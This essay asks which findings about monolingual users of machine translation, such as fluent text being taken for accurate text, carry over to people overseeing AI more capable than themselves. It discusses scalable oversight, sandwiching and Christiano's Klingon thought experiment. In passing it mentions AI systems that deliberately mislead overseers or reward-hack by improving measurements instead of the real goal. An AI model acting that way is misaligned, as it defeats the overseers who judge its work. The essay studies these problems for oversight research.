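# Where monolingual reliance on machine translation fails as an analogue of overseeing superhuman AI

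## The translation user and the overseer of superhuman AI

Machine translation software, now often a general-purpose language model, translates text or speech for millions of people, many of whom can read only one of the two languages involved. These monolingual users have to decide whether to act on a translation without being able to tell whether it is right. People who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves seem to face the same problem. Translation users are numerous and easy to study, which makes them a convenient source of evidence about AI oversight. Whether a particular finding about them applies to AI oversight depends on the finding and on how the two situations differ.

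Suppose a woman who reads English but no Spanish has official COVID-19 guidance in English and a machine translation of it, which she wants to share with a Spanish-speaking neighbour. *Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) reports an experiment that puts people in this position. English monolinguals saw an English sentence next to its Spanish translation and answered whether the Spanish was good enough to share safely and how confident they were. They then answered both questions again with the help of one of four kinds of feedback on the translation's quality. In the first round, the instructions simply asked them to do their best. Without feedback, a person with no Spanish can do little more than check that the numbers and names match and guess at words that resemble English ones before deciding whether to share the translation.

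The other case comes from AI laboratories. Anthropic reported that in August 2026 its model Claude "leads" 26% of its research and development work, meaning that Claude does most of a task from start to finish after a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that this definition does not require the person to understand what they approve. Among the remarks they collect from laboratory staff, Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as "roon" wrote that staff have no real choice but to ask one copy of a model to read what another copy has produced. Someone in that position who approves a change to a training method may know little more than that the tests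 passed and the summary made sense.

That is not yet a case of AI beyond human understanding. Bodkin and colleagues think the volume of output threatens to overwhelm reviewers long before its difficulty does, and their proposed remedy assumes that somebody could understand the work. In a "comprehension audit", independent auditors pick a piece of research and question the people responsible for it, who must answer without AI help. The work passes only if every important aspect can be explained by at least one of them. They are not required to explain the root causes of a model's behaviour beyond what the field understands, and the auditors could hardly judge such an explanation anyway. So laboratory oversight already ranges from output that staff have no time to read to questions that no one can answer. Superhuman AI, meaning a system that outperforms every human expert at the task in question,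 would move much more of the work towards the questions that no one can answer.

### Terms

The source is the text that goes into a translation system, and the target is the translation that comes out. Translation is inbound when it brings a text the user cannot read into her own language, as with a letter from a foreign landlord. It is outbound when it takes a text she can read or has written into a language she cannot read, as with the notice for the neighbour. *Translation in the Hands of Many* (Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues, 2025) makes much the same distinction, noting that lay users may not know the source language when they want the gist of something, and may not know the target language when they want to communicate.

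Fluency is how well a translation reads, and adequacy is how much of the source's meaning it keeps. A translation can have one without the other. "Take two tablets every day" is fluent English, but it is a dangerous translation of a sentence that means "take one tablet every two days." An inbound reader can judge the translation's fluency but not its adequacy, and an outbound sender can judge neither. A critical error is a mistake, like this one, that could do real harm if someone acted on it. Over-reliance is accepting machine output that is wrong, though some studies define the term differently.

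Users can do one check themselves, called back-translation, by translating the output back into the source language and comparing the result with the original. Savoldi and colleagues say that lay users commonly resort to it and often have to do it manually, but that its soundness is disputed.

The overseer of a superhuman AI is the person or group who must judge, correct or approve what it does. Scalable oversight refers to methods meant to let overseers supervise systems more capable than they are. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) also use the term for the underlying problem in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. They expect future overseers to have plenty of tools, including a capable AI system that they cannot trust, but no straightforward way to be certain that any particular decision is correct. Such overseers lack ground truth, a correct answer that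 somebody knows independently of the system being judged.

### The two cases side by side

| Feature | Monolingual translation user | Overseer of superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who produces the output | A translation system, often a general-purpose language model | An AI system that outperforms every human expert at the task |
| Who judges it | Usually one person with no training in translation | A person or team, perhaps expert in the field but weaker at the task than the system |
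| What the judge can see | Outbound: a readable source and an unreadable target. Inbound: the reverse | The request, the output, test results and whatever explanation the system gives, but perhaps not what makes the output right or wrong |
| Who else could judge | Anyone who reads both languages well | No human expert; other AI systems, which need oversight themselves |
| What an error costs | Anything from embarrassment to an arrest or a threat to life | Anything from wasted work to flaws that pass into later models, where they may escape detection |

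The two cases are most alike in the middle of the table, where someone must accept or reject work whose quality they cannot judge. Errors can do serious harm in both cases, and Savoldi and colleagues cite life-threatening mistranslations and an arrest. But a bad translation mostly hurts the people in the exchange, whereas a flaw in AI research can end up inside a trained model. Bodkin and colleagues observe that removing the flaw then means retraining the model, if anyone notices it.

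At least four differences could undermine an inference from translation users to overseers of superhuman AI. First, bilingual experts can settle whether a translation is right, but an overseer cannot consult a human more capable than a superhuman system. Second, translation errors tend to be confined to a wrong word or sentence, while an error in a research programme or a long plan can run through all of it. Third, translation systems have no aims of their own, but an overseer may face a system that misleads her on purpose or has learned reward hacking, which is scoring well on a measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Fourth, the translation user often knows the intended meaning from having read or written the original, while an overseer may be asking because she does not know the answer.

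Researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, have used translation as a model problem. In 2020, Paul Christiano asked how anyone could train a model to translate an alien language that no bilingual speaks. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra listed translation between English and French among the tasks for "sandwiching", an experiment in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do and experts then grade the result. Both were looking for ways to train and supervise models, and neither considered the habits of ordinary translation users. Bowman and colleagues, who adopted Cotra's design, however, call the position of their non-expert participants analogous to the one humanity will be in with more capable models, though they add that current systems differ from future ones in many important ways.

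A sustained argument from monolingual translation users to AI overseers is harder to find, though one may well exist. The closest is a short passage in *AI-Resilient Interfaces* (2024), which covers interfaces that help people notice and judge an AI system's choices. The passage ranks translation users by how well they know the other language. Experienced speakers notice subtle choices, people with some knowledge may notice gross errors, and people with none struggle to spot any mistake. Mistakes are harder to spot in speech because the listener cannot compare the two versions side by side. Every human overseer of a superhuman system might be in the same position as the user who doesn't know the language. That is a reason to take the comparison seriously, but it doesn't establish which findings about those users would also apply to overseers.

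### When a difference matters

Any two situations differ in countless ways, so a list of differences can't by itself settle whether an analogy holds. *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, surveys philosophers' accounts of what else is needed. The basic vocabulary goes back to John Maynard Keynes in 1921. An argument from analogy uses a case we know something about to draw a conclusion about a less familiar one. (The literature calls these the source and target domains, which are unrelated to a translator's source and target.) The positive analogy is everything the two cases are known to share, and the negative analogy is every way they are known to differ. The neutral analogy is what we know about the familiar case without knowing whether it holds in the other. Here the positive analogy includes a judge who cannot verify the output, and the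 negative analogy includes the four differences. A finding about translation users belongs to the neutral analogy until someone tests it on overseers.

Counting similarities for an analogy and differences against it does not measure the strength of the argument. Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" among swans and "is congruent with" among line segments obey the same formal rules. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody would conclude that congruent line segments do too, because the shared formal rules have no bearing on why swans flock.

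Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, looked instead at the relations inside each case. She required that the two cases share observable features, that there be a causal link in the familiar case between those features and the one being carried over, and that the cases have no known essential difference. Some analogies fail the last condition. Physicists had modelled heat conduction on fluid flow, but Hesse held that this analogy became unacceptable once they learned that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluid flow.

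The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Hesse applies the word "essential" to the analogy as a whole, even though what counts as essential depends on the conclusion one wants to draw. The existence of bilingual experts, for example, might be vital to one finding about translation users and irrelevant to another, so the question of whether translation is "a good analogy" for AI oversight has no useful answer.

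Paul Bartha's 2010 account fixes this by starting from the particular inference. One first spells out how the shared features are connected to the conclusion in the familiar case, to identify the features the conclusion depends on. One then checks whether any of those features is known to be missing in the new case, which would be a critical disanalogy. For translation and oversight, this means that a difference defeats a lesson only if the lesson depends on the feature that differs.

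A line of British liability cases illustrates the rule. In 1932 the House of Lords held the maker of a bottle of ginger beer liable to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The court argued that the maker owed her reasonable care because carelessness could foreseeably harm her and she had no possibility of examining the product first. A later court extended the principle to an engineering firm whose negligent repair made a lift collapse. But the principle did not cover a workman injured by a defective crane, because he had the opportunity to examine the crane and even knew about the defects. The duty depended on whether the victim had a chance to inspect the object, not on what kind of object it was, so the crane case was decided differently even though a crane is far more like a lift than a lift is like a bottle of ginger beer.

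Studies of people who use translations they cannot check suggest five candidate lessons for AI oversight:

1. Readers take fluent text for accurate text.
2. People rely on output they doubt because they have no other way to proceed.
3. Meeting the consequences of an error changes later reliance.
4. Aids that let people compare work better than aids that give a verdict.
5. People confirm good output better than they catch bad output.

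Whether the rule applies to any of these depends on why it holds among translation users. If readers take fluent text for accurate text because fluency is all they can see, the rule should carry over to overseers who also see only the surface. It makes no difference that the reader could ask a bilingual, since the reader isn't asking. But if readers have learned from years of mostly correct translations that fluent output can usually be trusted, the rule depends on a track record that somebody was able to check, and the overseer of a superhuman system may not have one.

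John Norton, a philosopher of science, doubts that any general rule can justify arguments from analogy, since in his view their justification comes entirely from facts specific to the cases. The rule above is compatible with that objection because it only identifies which facts to look for.

Often nobody will have found them. Hesse would reject an analogy with no causal knowledge behind it, which seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory. He knew that pointed metal attracts the fluid, and he guessed that it would attract lightning too, though he had no causal account linking the twelve properties to this one. He concluded that somebody should try the experiment. Similarly, if the cause of a finding about translation users is unknown, the finding can give us a reason to look for the same effect in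 people who oversee AI, but not much more.

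## What people do with translations they cannot check

Much of the evidence for the five lessons comes from one experiment that Xiao, Zhang and colleagues ran at Planet Word, a language museum in Washington, D.C., and reported in *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025). Visitors helped a fictional Spanish speaker retrace her steps through the building to find something she had lost.

### The museum experiment

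Each visitor read four short Spanish messages, each with an English translation. For each message, they rated the translation as correct, unclear or problematic, chose which of two pictures showed the place described in the Spanish, and rated their confidence in that choice from 1 to 5. They then learned whether their choice was right. The first translation was correct, which gave visitors a chance to build some trust before they saw errors in the second and third. The fourth was also correct. Each visitor saw only one of three kinds of error.

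| Kind of error | What the Spanish means | English shown | Right picture | Wrong picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency error without impact | I touched the white speakers hanging from the tree | "I touched the white speakers hanging from the aol" | Two women touching speakers in a tree | A purple wall with screens and microphones |
| Adequacy error without impact | There were several small screens | "There were several girls in glasses" | A globe of screens showing women in glasses | A video of one person talking |
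| Adequacy error with impact | There were several small screens | "There were several girls in glasses" | Several framed screens on a wall | An audience watching a girl in glasses on a large screen |

The mistranslation arises because the Spanish word *chicas* can mean "small" or "girls". It is harmless in the second row, where the right picture happens to contain women in glasses, but in the third row it leads readers to the wrong picture. Two of the four messages used for each kind of adequacy error were nearly identical and had the same mistranslation, but went with different pictures.

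The analysis covers 452 visitors, of whom 63 reported no Spanish, 353 some and 36 a high level. Highly proficient visitors noticed errors of every kind. Those with some Spanish noticed fluency errors but missed adequacy errors. Visitors with no Spanish didn't rate any kind of flawed translation significantly lower than a correct one. They missed even the fluency errors, which native English speakers had spotted in the English when the researchers tested their materials.

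The choice of picture followed a similar pattern. Visitors with no Spanish or only some did worse when an adequacy error pointed to the wrong picture, while highly proficient visitors did about as well regardless of the kind of error. People with more Spanish were more confident, but the kind of error had no detectable effect on confidence, so visitors misled by a mistranslation did not seem any less sure of their choice.

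The most surprising of these results is that people with no Spanish missed errors in their own language, but it is also one of the less secure. The 63 people formed three groups of about 21, and each person rated two flawed translations. A real difference could easily go undetected in groups that small. The 36 highly proficient visitors formed groups of only about 12, so the finding that they seemed unaffected by misleading translations needs the same caution.

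The errors were also artificial. Xiao and colleagues needed short messages that matched pictures of the museum, so they collected mistakes from language models and altered the Spanish to produce more. Some of these errors fit their labels badly. They labelled "I wrote my thoughts on the sticky book" a fluency error, although the original sentence was about writing on a sticky note. "I listened to the babbles of a little baby" was labelled an adequacy error, but it omits only that the baby is a girl.

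### Lesson 1: readers take fluent text for accurate text

A small earlier survey, *Fluency Over Adequacy* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2018), supports this lesson more directly. In it, 89 people in the United States read five machine-translated news passages without the originals. After each passage, they rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation and rated their trust again. The first three passages and the last were good translations. The fourth was good for one group, disfluent for another, and fluent but misleading for a third.

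Average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31 after the disfluent passage. After the misleading one it fell by only 0.21, which was not significantly different from the group that saw only good translations. Readers' average trust in the misleading passage itself did not fall once they had seen the human version, going from 3.00 to 3.11.

Martindale and Carpuat had expected the misleading passage to reduce trust more than the disfluent one, but found the opposite. They suggest that either fluency matters more to readers or readers find adequacy harder to judge. They never checked whether readers understood the human translation, so some readers may not have realised they had been misled. The study also used only one example of each kind of error. Half the readers who answered every other comprehension question correctly got the one on the disfluent passage wrong, so trust may have fallen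 because readers couldn't make sense of the passage.

In both experiments, clumsy English put people off a system more than a wrong meaning that had no consequences for them. The results differed for people who could judge only the English. Survey readers reacted strongly to disfluent text, whereas museum visitors who knew no Spanish showed no clear reaction. The errors in the museum were milder, often one odd word in a short sentence, and the group of visitors without Spanish was small. Visitors could also see the Spanish beside the translation and may have assumed that the original was odd too, though nobody asked them.

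Readers can also misunderstand a translation without finding anything wrong with it. Ayvazyan, Hao and Pym (2026), in *Generative AI translations in high-stakes emergency messaging*, gave students ChatGPT translations of earthquake instructions in their own language, Chinese or Spanish, without the English original. One instruction told people who have difficulty remembering things to keep a simple list of what to do. Of 65 Chinese-speaking respondents, 30 understood it, 35 got it wrong and none chose "not sure". For the Spanish translation of "do not use a doorway", a warning against sheltering in a door frame, 21 respondents answered correctly, 21 answered incorrectly and five chose "not sure". ChatGPT made the mistakes itself, and in an earthquake they could kill someone, but the researchers concentrated them in a shortened text. The students were also in a classroom and in no danger.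 Their answers show misunderstanding with little admitted doubt, but not that fluency caused them to trust the translations.

People who can compare a translation with its original don't always rate the more readable translation higher. Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, showed 306 people an English text beside what was supposedly its translation into Chinese and back. Some saw a version that ChatGPT had written to be easy to read, and others saw one to which a researcher had restored lost content. For simple stories, the more faithful version scored higher, at 5.85 against 5.27 on a seven-point scale. For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the scores were 5.23 and 5.21. Readers noticed lost content when the original was easy, but apparently not when it was hard. The comparison is limited because it used only two texts at each level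 and tested the two versions in different periods. Still, the easier version didn't score higher in either case, so the claim that ease of reading wins people over seems safest for readers who have no usable original to compare with.

### Lesson 2: people rely on output they doubt because they have no other way to proceed

In their boldest claim, Xiao and colleagues conclude that people who don't know the source language over-rely on translations because they don't know what else to do, not because they are confident in the translations. If so, telling people that machine translation makes mistakes would do little good, since they would already suspect it and would still have nothing better to rely on.

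The experiment did not measure that reason. Visitors with less Spanish were less confident, but they were asked about their choice of picture, which they could doubt without doubting the translation. When asked about the translation itself, those with no Spanish rated flawed translations about as highly as correct ones. They seem more likely to have missed the problems than to have noticed them and carried on.

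At least some of the visitors did have a strategy. At the end, visitors said whether they had gone by intuition, compared the Spanish with the English, or used their knowledge of Spanish. People who knew less Spanish were more likely to report comparing the texts, but comparing didn't help them much. This supports the narrower claim that they lacked a method that worked, though even that claim relies on people's own accounts of what they did.

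Visitors also had no alternative to relying on the translation, because they had to pick one of two pictures and could not decline, consult a Spanish speaker or try another translation. Those who doubted the English would usually have picked the same picture as those who believed it, so we cannot tell from the choices whether a visitor trusted the translation. The earthquake questionnaire did let students say they didn't know, and few did. This is some evidence against the idea that people mostly know they are guessing, although students may not like to admit ignorance on a quiz.

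Other evidence for this lesson is thin. Savoldi and colleagues cite research in which users felt uncomfortable when a system withheld translations that might be flawed, and infer that users would rather have a warning than nothing. *Machine Translation in the Wild* (2026), a study of the translation feature on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, suggests, but did not test, that users who don't know a language may accept its translations by default. It also cites work by Qiu and Pym in which language learners trusted mistranslated subtitles over their own understanding of the language.

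### Lesson 3: meeting the consequences of an error changes later reliance

At the end of the museum task, visitors rated how willing they would be to use the translator again, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 2.81 after fluency errors, 2.90 after adequacy errors with impact and 3.00 after adequacy errors without impact. Xiao and colleagues report that the first two averages were both significantly lower than the third but not significantly different from each other. Spanish proficiency made no significant difference.

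The relevant comparison for this lesson is between the two kinds of adequacy error. Visitors who believed a harmless mistranslation still picked the right picture and were told so, which gave them no reason to think worse of the translator, while those who believed a harmful one were told they were wrong. The two groups' average willingness differed by 0.1 points on a five-point scale. The reported standard error of each average is about 0.2, so the difference seems unlikely to be reliable unless much of the uncertainty is common to both groups. No group saw only correct translations, so the experiment cannot show how much any of the errors lowered willingness.

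Visitors whose translations had fluency errors, which did not point to the wrong picture, were the least willing on average to use the translator again. Fluency errors made people at least as reluctant as misleading errors did, so a change in willingness does not necessarily mean that people learned from consequences.

The 2018 survey's results differ from the museum experiment's on this point too. Readers who saw that a fluent passage had misled them lost no significant amount of trust. One plausible reason is that the mistake had no consequences for them, whereas the museum visitors lost points. Participants were also scored on their performance in the 2016 face-recognition experiment on which Martindale and Carpuat had based their prediction, and they lost more trust in a system after accepting a wrong suggestion than after rejecting one. Such changes may not last, since trust in the survey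 recovered fully as soon as readers saw one more good translation.

The museum result also does not show a change in reliance. Visitors only said whether they would be willing to reuse a translator that they would probably never encounter again. The fourth translation came after the errors, so responses to it might have revealed a change in behaviour, but the analysis grouped it with the first because both were correct.

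*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) tracked how people's expectations of a speech translator changed as they worked with it. People with fluent or intermediate knowledge of the source language improved steadily, but those with only basic knowledge struggled to update their expectations. If this holds more widely, the people who depend most on translation learn less than others from using it.

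### Lesson 4: aids that let people compare work better than aids that give a verdict

The main support is *Should I Share this Translation?*, in which back-translations and question-and-answer tables generally helped 73 English speakers more than error highlights or written quality assessments did. Similarly, in the speech-translation study, the system's transcript of the speech worked best because it gave clues to where an error came from, while highlighting suspected errors made people more accurate but encouraged over-reliance.

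However, showing two texts side by side is not enough. The museum visitors had both the Spanish and the English, and those who encountered misleading errors were more likely to report comparing them, but people without good Spanish still chose badly. An aid has to let users compare texts in a language they can read. The ratings of the *Meditations* passages suggest that even this may fail when the text is difficult, since participants had two English versions and still did not rate the faithful one any higher.

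### Lesson 5: people confirm good output better than they catch bad output

Participants in *Should I Share this Translation?* were better at recognising good translations than at spotting bad ones, and museum visitors without strong Spanish did worse with misleading translations than with correct ones. Neither result requires an ability to tell when a translation is good, because someone who accepts every translation without reading it will be right about all the good ones and wrong about all the bad ones. People could simply be accepting translations by default, either because the text is fluent or because they have nothing else to go on.

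## Bilingual experts can be asked

*Outbound Translation User Interface Ptakopet* (2019) describes a pilot study in which people wrote messages for translation into German and revised them with the help of a back-translation until they were satisfied. An annotator with an excellent command of German then rated how well Germans would understand each translation, from 1 (best) to 5. Revising improved the average rating from 3.85 for the first usable version to 2.77 for the final one. But 24% of the final translations still got the worst possible score, even though the users had been satisfied with them. The researchers assume that their interface had misled these users.

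Only someone who reads German could have found that out, and most of what we know about how people misjudge translations depends on bilingual graders like this one. Bilingual experts can also spot-check translations in everyday use, help developers correct a system, and show afterwards that a translation was wrong, which someone harmed by it may need to prove. No human can do these things for an overseer of superhuman AI.

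Experts can sometimes check a translation system before anyone uses it. Swiss forecasters publish avalanche warnings in four languages by assembling sentences from a fixed catalogue, and they have no time for proofreading. *Fully automatic multi-language translation with a catalogue of phrases* (2015) explains how experts checked the catalogue beforehand, even though it can produce trillions of sentences. Translators read randomly generated examples, the catalogue's author went through every option in all four languages side by side, and avalanche experts wrote and checked fictitious bulletins in their native languages. This works because the catalogue is a finite list of parts, whereas a general-purpose translation system has no such list to check.

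Experts can also decide in advance what will count as a mistake. Contributors to the *Last Translation Benchmark* (2026) write texts that are hard to translate, with enough context to remove any ambiguity. For example, "We looked for a match" is not acceptable until the sentence makes clear whether the point was to light a fire or play a game. Contributors then write pass-or-fail rules, and at most two automatic translations may pass all of them. An AI judge marks the translations using these rules, which were written by someone who knew what the text meant.

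### How much a spot check shows

Suppose a hospital has a 200-sentence guide for patients and a machine translation of it. A bilingual grader picks 20 sentences at random and finds none of them badly wrong. If a share *p* of the system's sentences is bad, the chance of drawing 20 good ones is (1 − *p*)²⁰. At *p* = 14% that chance is just under 5%, so the grader can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 14%. (That treats the sentences as draws from an endless supply. For this particular document the exact limit is 26 bad sentences, or 13%.)

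Stronger claims need much larger samples, all of them free of bad sentences:

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Clean random sentences needed |
|---|---|
| The system gets at most 14% of such sentences badly wrong | 20 |
| The system gets at most 1% of such sentences badly wrong | 299 |
| This 200-sentence document contains at most two bad sentences | 126 |
| This 200-sentence document contains no bad sentences | 190 |

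If the document contains a single critical error, such as a wrong dose, a sample of 20 will miss it nine times out of ten. To rule out such an error, the grader would have to read nearly the whole document. The figures for the system also depend on errors occurring independently, so they are less reliable when errors cluster.

Real audits can be much smaller. *XLGoBench* (2026), a set of algorithmic puzzles for testing language models in several languages, had native speakers spot-check five full prompts in each language. Five clean prompts would, on their own, leave an upper limit of 45% on the error rate. But the developers had built each prompt from about five templates, and native speakers had also compared the translated templates with the English, so the spot-check only had to confirm that the templates made sense together.

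These calculations assume that the grader notices every bad sentence. If she catches only half of them, 20 clean grades put the limit at 28% rather than 14%. If she catches one in ten, 20 clean grades set no limit at all, although 300 would bring it down to about 10%. A weak grader can therefore compensate by grading more sentences, provided we know what fraction of the bad ones she catches. To measure that fraction, we need sentences with known errors.

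Without a grader, a monolingual reader can't learn how accurate a system is by sampling more of its translations. If one system gets 1% of sentences badly wrong and an equally fluent one gets 20% badly wrong, twenty clean grades are about 71 times as likely with the better system, which is strong evidence. Without grades, she sees fluent sentences in either case, however many she reads, and nothing she can observe depends on whether the translations are right. She needs to find other evidence that does depend on it.

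### Klingon without interpreters

In a 2020 thought experiment, Paul Christiano supposed that we have plenty of English text and plenty of text in an alien language, Klingon, but no text in both and no one who speaks both. We train a GPT-style language model on the mixture, and it becomes fluent in each language. In some sense the model now knows a lot about what Klingon phrases mean, and Christiano asked how we could train it to express that knowledge in English. He wanted more than a sentence-by-sentence translation. A good model might explain that a phrase is an idiom for great uncertainty, or that a word refers to a small animal, probably something like a frog.

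Techniques for translating without matched texts already existed, but Christiano saw no reason to think they used everything the model had learned. As far as he knew, they also didn't let the model express uncertainty or explain a difficult phrase to a user. He also wanted a method that would work on problems other than translation.

Training a model on human feedback usually involves having people compare two outputs and rewarding the model for the one they prefer. Someone who knows no Klingon can't tell which of two English explanations of a Klingon sentence is better. If she picks the one that reads better, the training rewards fluency.

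Debate, in which two models argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, is little better. It works by breaking a disagreement into smaller questions until the judge can settle one. Suppose one model claims that "qapla" means "great success" and the other that it means "minor success". They can cite passages containing the word, but each passage is weak evidence, and to interpret it they have to agree on what the surrounding words mean. That may be no easier than the original question. The models might not even be able to produce the evidence, just as a fluent Spanish speaker can't list all the sentences from which she learned a word.

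Christiano's tentative remedy was to train a second model, a helper, to explain Klingon phrases. A person reads a Klingon passage with the helper's explanations and predicts the next word, and training adjusts the helper to improve her predictions. She then uses the same helper to judge proposed translations, and her judgements train the translator. Checking the predictions requires no bilingual, because the next word is already in the text.

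A false explanation can produce a right prediction. One reader imagined a passage listing fruit, in which the next word is Klingon for "pineapple". The helper could tell the person the word or make up a story about a spiky fruit that goes on pizza. Either way, the person would predict correctly and learn nothing true about the passage. Another reader thought that having a person make predictions would still help a lot, because wrong meanings should usually lead to wrong guesses.

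Christiano had already conceded that the scheme needs some independent reason to prefer certain helpers over others, because otherwise the best helper might be another copy of the model nobody understands. He had no credible way to supply that reason for complex programs, though he later allowed that a crude preference for helpers that mostly explain what terms mean might be enough for translation.

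Readers also suggested having two debaters each write an entire English–Klingon dictionary, with a judge checking which one helped more with a random passage. Christiano replied that this would probably take far too many resources to repeat throughout training, and that a dictionary leaves out most of what a translator knows. Another suggestion was to have the model complete a sentence about what researchers had concluded a Klingon phrase meant. He answered that this would at best predict what human researchers would conclude, so it wouldn't take anyone beyond what humans can do.

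He expected the same situation to arise wherever a model has learned something from data that it can't justify step by step. If a model predicts that a business plan will make a lot of money but can't justify the prediction, a user who ignores it may fall behind competitors. If the user follows it, they can judge the model only by results, and a system trained on measured results may learn to improve the measurements instead of the business.

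### Translating whales

Researchers who hope to translate sperm whale communication face a real case of the Klingon problem. In *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022) imagine a mermaid fluent in both English and whale, and define a translator's error rate as the share of whale messages it translates differently from her. Her translations define ground truth, but she doesn't exist, so researchers can't use her to grade a real translator.

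Instead of relying on a bilingual expert, they assume a "prior", a model of which English translations are plausible, and choose the translator whose output is most plausible overall. They illustrate this with four English sentences (sharks eat salmon, salmon eat herring, sharks eat sharks, herring eat mysidacea) and three Welsh ones (*bwytaodd siarc siarc*, *bwytaodd eog bennog*, *bwytaodd siarc eog*). *Bwytaodd* appears in every Welsh sentence, so it probably means "eat". *Siarc* probably means "sharks", because each is the only word in its language that appears twice in one sentence. *Eog* appears with *siarc*, so it should be "salmon", which leaves "herring" for *bennog*. This gives a roughly correct translation without a bilingual expert.

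The puzzle works because the pattern of who eats whom fits in only one way. In the general version, English has *n* concepts, *r* of which also occur in the other language, and each English concept has on average *d* links to others. The two languages agree on those links to a degree *α*, where 1 is complete agreement. After *m* source sentences, with at least 99% probability and up to a constant factor, the error is at most

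log *n* / (*α*²*d*) + (1/*α*) × √(*r* log *n* / *m*)

The second term shrinks towards zero as *m* grows, but the first does not depend on *m*. More recordings therefore can't remove the ambiguity that arises when, say, two groups of three concepts are linked in the same pattern. The first term falls only if the language is richer or the two languages have more in common. If *α* halves, *d* has to quadruple to compensate.

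This qualifies the claim that sampling without a grader is useless, because extra text helps if we already know something about what correct translations would look like. But plausible output is good evidence only when the translator had little freedom to produce it regardless of the source. In a second theorem by Goldwasser and colleagues, the bound on the error therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of translators to choose from. A simple rule that turns thousands of whale sounds into sensible English probably has something right, whereas a large language model could write sensible English about whales without using the sounds at all. The theorems also describe deliberately simplified languages, and the experiments that confirm them used synthetic data, in one case with only nine or ten concepts.

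*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a test for this problem of fluent, plausible but invented translations. A sequence of messages is translated one segment at a time, and the test checks how often the translations make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. A translator that invents a plausible sentence for each segment cannot make the sentences fit together, so the original order should make more sense only about as often as expected by chance. The test needs no reference translation and no contact with the animals.

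The shuffle test could still miss consistent mistakes. If a translator always wrote "herring" where the whales meant squid, the translated conversation would still be coherent. Paradise and colleagues tried the test on constructed languages and on human languages with little available data, where its scores correlated closely with standard evaluations based on reference translations. Applying the test to whales assumes that this correlation holds for a language where nobody can check it. AI overseers would make the same kind of assumption if they validated a method on problems experts can grade and then used it on problems experts can't.

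### Getting hold of an expert

Many translation users have less access to a bilingual expert than this comparison suggests. In the United States, *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency* (eCFR, Title 45, section 92.201), a federal regulation on health care, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care. It also requires review if accuracy is essential or the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language.

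The requirement was still in force in July 2026. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down other parts of the 2024 rule on discrimination in health care, to the extent that they covered gender identity. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the remaining provisions stand, and section 92.201 is not among those the court voided. HHS also said it would keep enforcing protections against national origin discrimination, and it accepts complaints from people who believe that they or others have experienced such discrimination.

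But review may come too late for the patient. McDermott Will & Emery's *HHS Letter Reiterates Expectations for Language Accessibility* says the department requires review of critical documents "as soon as practicable", which seems to let someone act on a translation before anyone has checked it. Mondaq's *AI in Healthcare Translation and Interpretive Services* calls the federal framework ambiguous and notes that states have their own differing review requirements.

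Redress has also become less certain. In December 2025 the National Health Law Program (2025) advised that two sets of federal health rules, one of which implements Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, covered unintentional as well as intentional discrimination against people with limited English. In July 2026 the department removed liability for disparate impact from its Title VI regulations, as LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026) reports. Disparate impact means a discriminatory effect without a discriminatory purpose, and most harm from a bad translation would be of this kind. The change did not concern section 92.201 itself.

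Even hospitals that want to comply may struggle to find qualified interpreters and translators, especially for less common languages, according to a recent US Commission on Civil Rights report summarised in Becker's Hospital Review's *What the New U.S. Civil Rights Language Access Report Means for Healthcare*. Some providers rely on family members, children or untrained bilingual staff instead, and some rely too much on machine translation without clear quality controls. The shortage could get worse if cheap machine translation makes it harder to earn a living as a translator, though this is a guess.

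A patient who cannot reach a translator is, for the moment, in much the same position as an overseer with no one to ask. But a bilingual expert could still discover the patient's mistranslation a week later, or a year later in court. If no human can judge an AI system's work, the overseer cannot get a human judgment by waiting longer or paying more.

Available experts may also disagree. In *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, Haznitrama and Oh (2026) argue that the usual measures assess whether a sentence keeps its meaning but not whether the conversation succeeds. Their evaluation therefore adds criteria for intent, naturalness and social appropriateness. Two bilinguals might agree that a translated request is accurate but differ on whether it sounds rude.

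This matters more as systems improve, because the remaining differences between the best ones may be of this kind. The *Last Translation Benchmark* relies on people still being able to find inputs that most systems translate badly. But their task is to find failures, which is easier than ranking two translations with no obvious fault. Experts could become unable to tell which of two systems is better well before they become unable to catch a serious mistake, and catching serious mistakes is more important for safety.

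### Superhuman work that people can still check

The difference is also smaller than it looks on the AI side, because some work that no human could have produced is easy to check. Suppose an AI system writes hundreds of mathematical manuscripts, some with proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer program can check every step. A mathematician who couldn't have found such a proof, or even followed it, can still rely on the checker. She does have to check that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the manuscript. This is itself a translation check, but a statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

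For manuscripts without a Lean proof, the overseer would need a mathematician who can follow the argument. So a single system could produce both work that a machine can verify and work that needs an expert. Where machine verification is possible, overseers of advanced AI are better off than translation users, because no program can prove that a Spanish sentence means the same as an English one.

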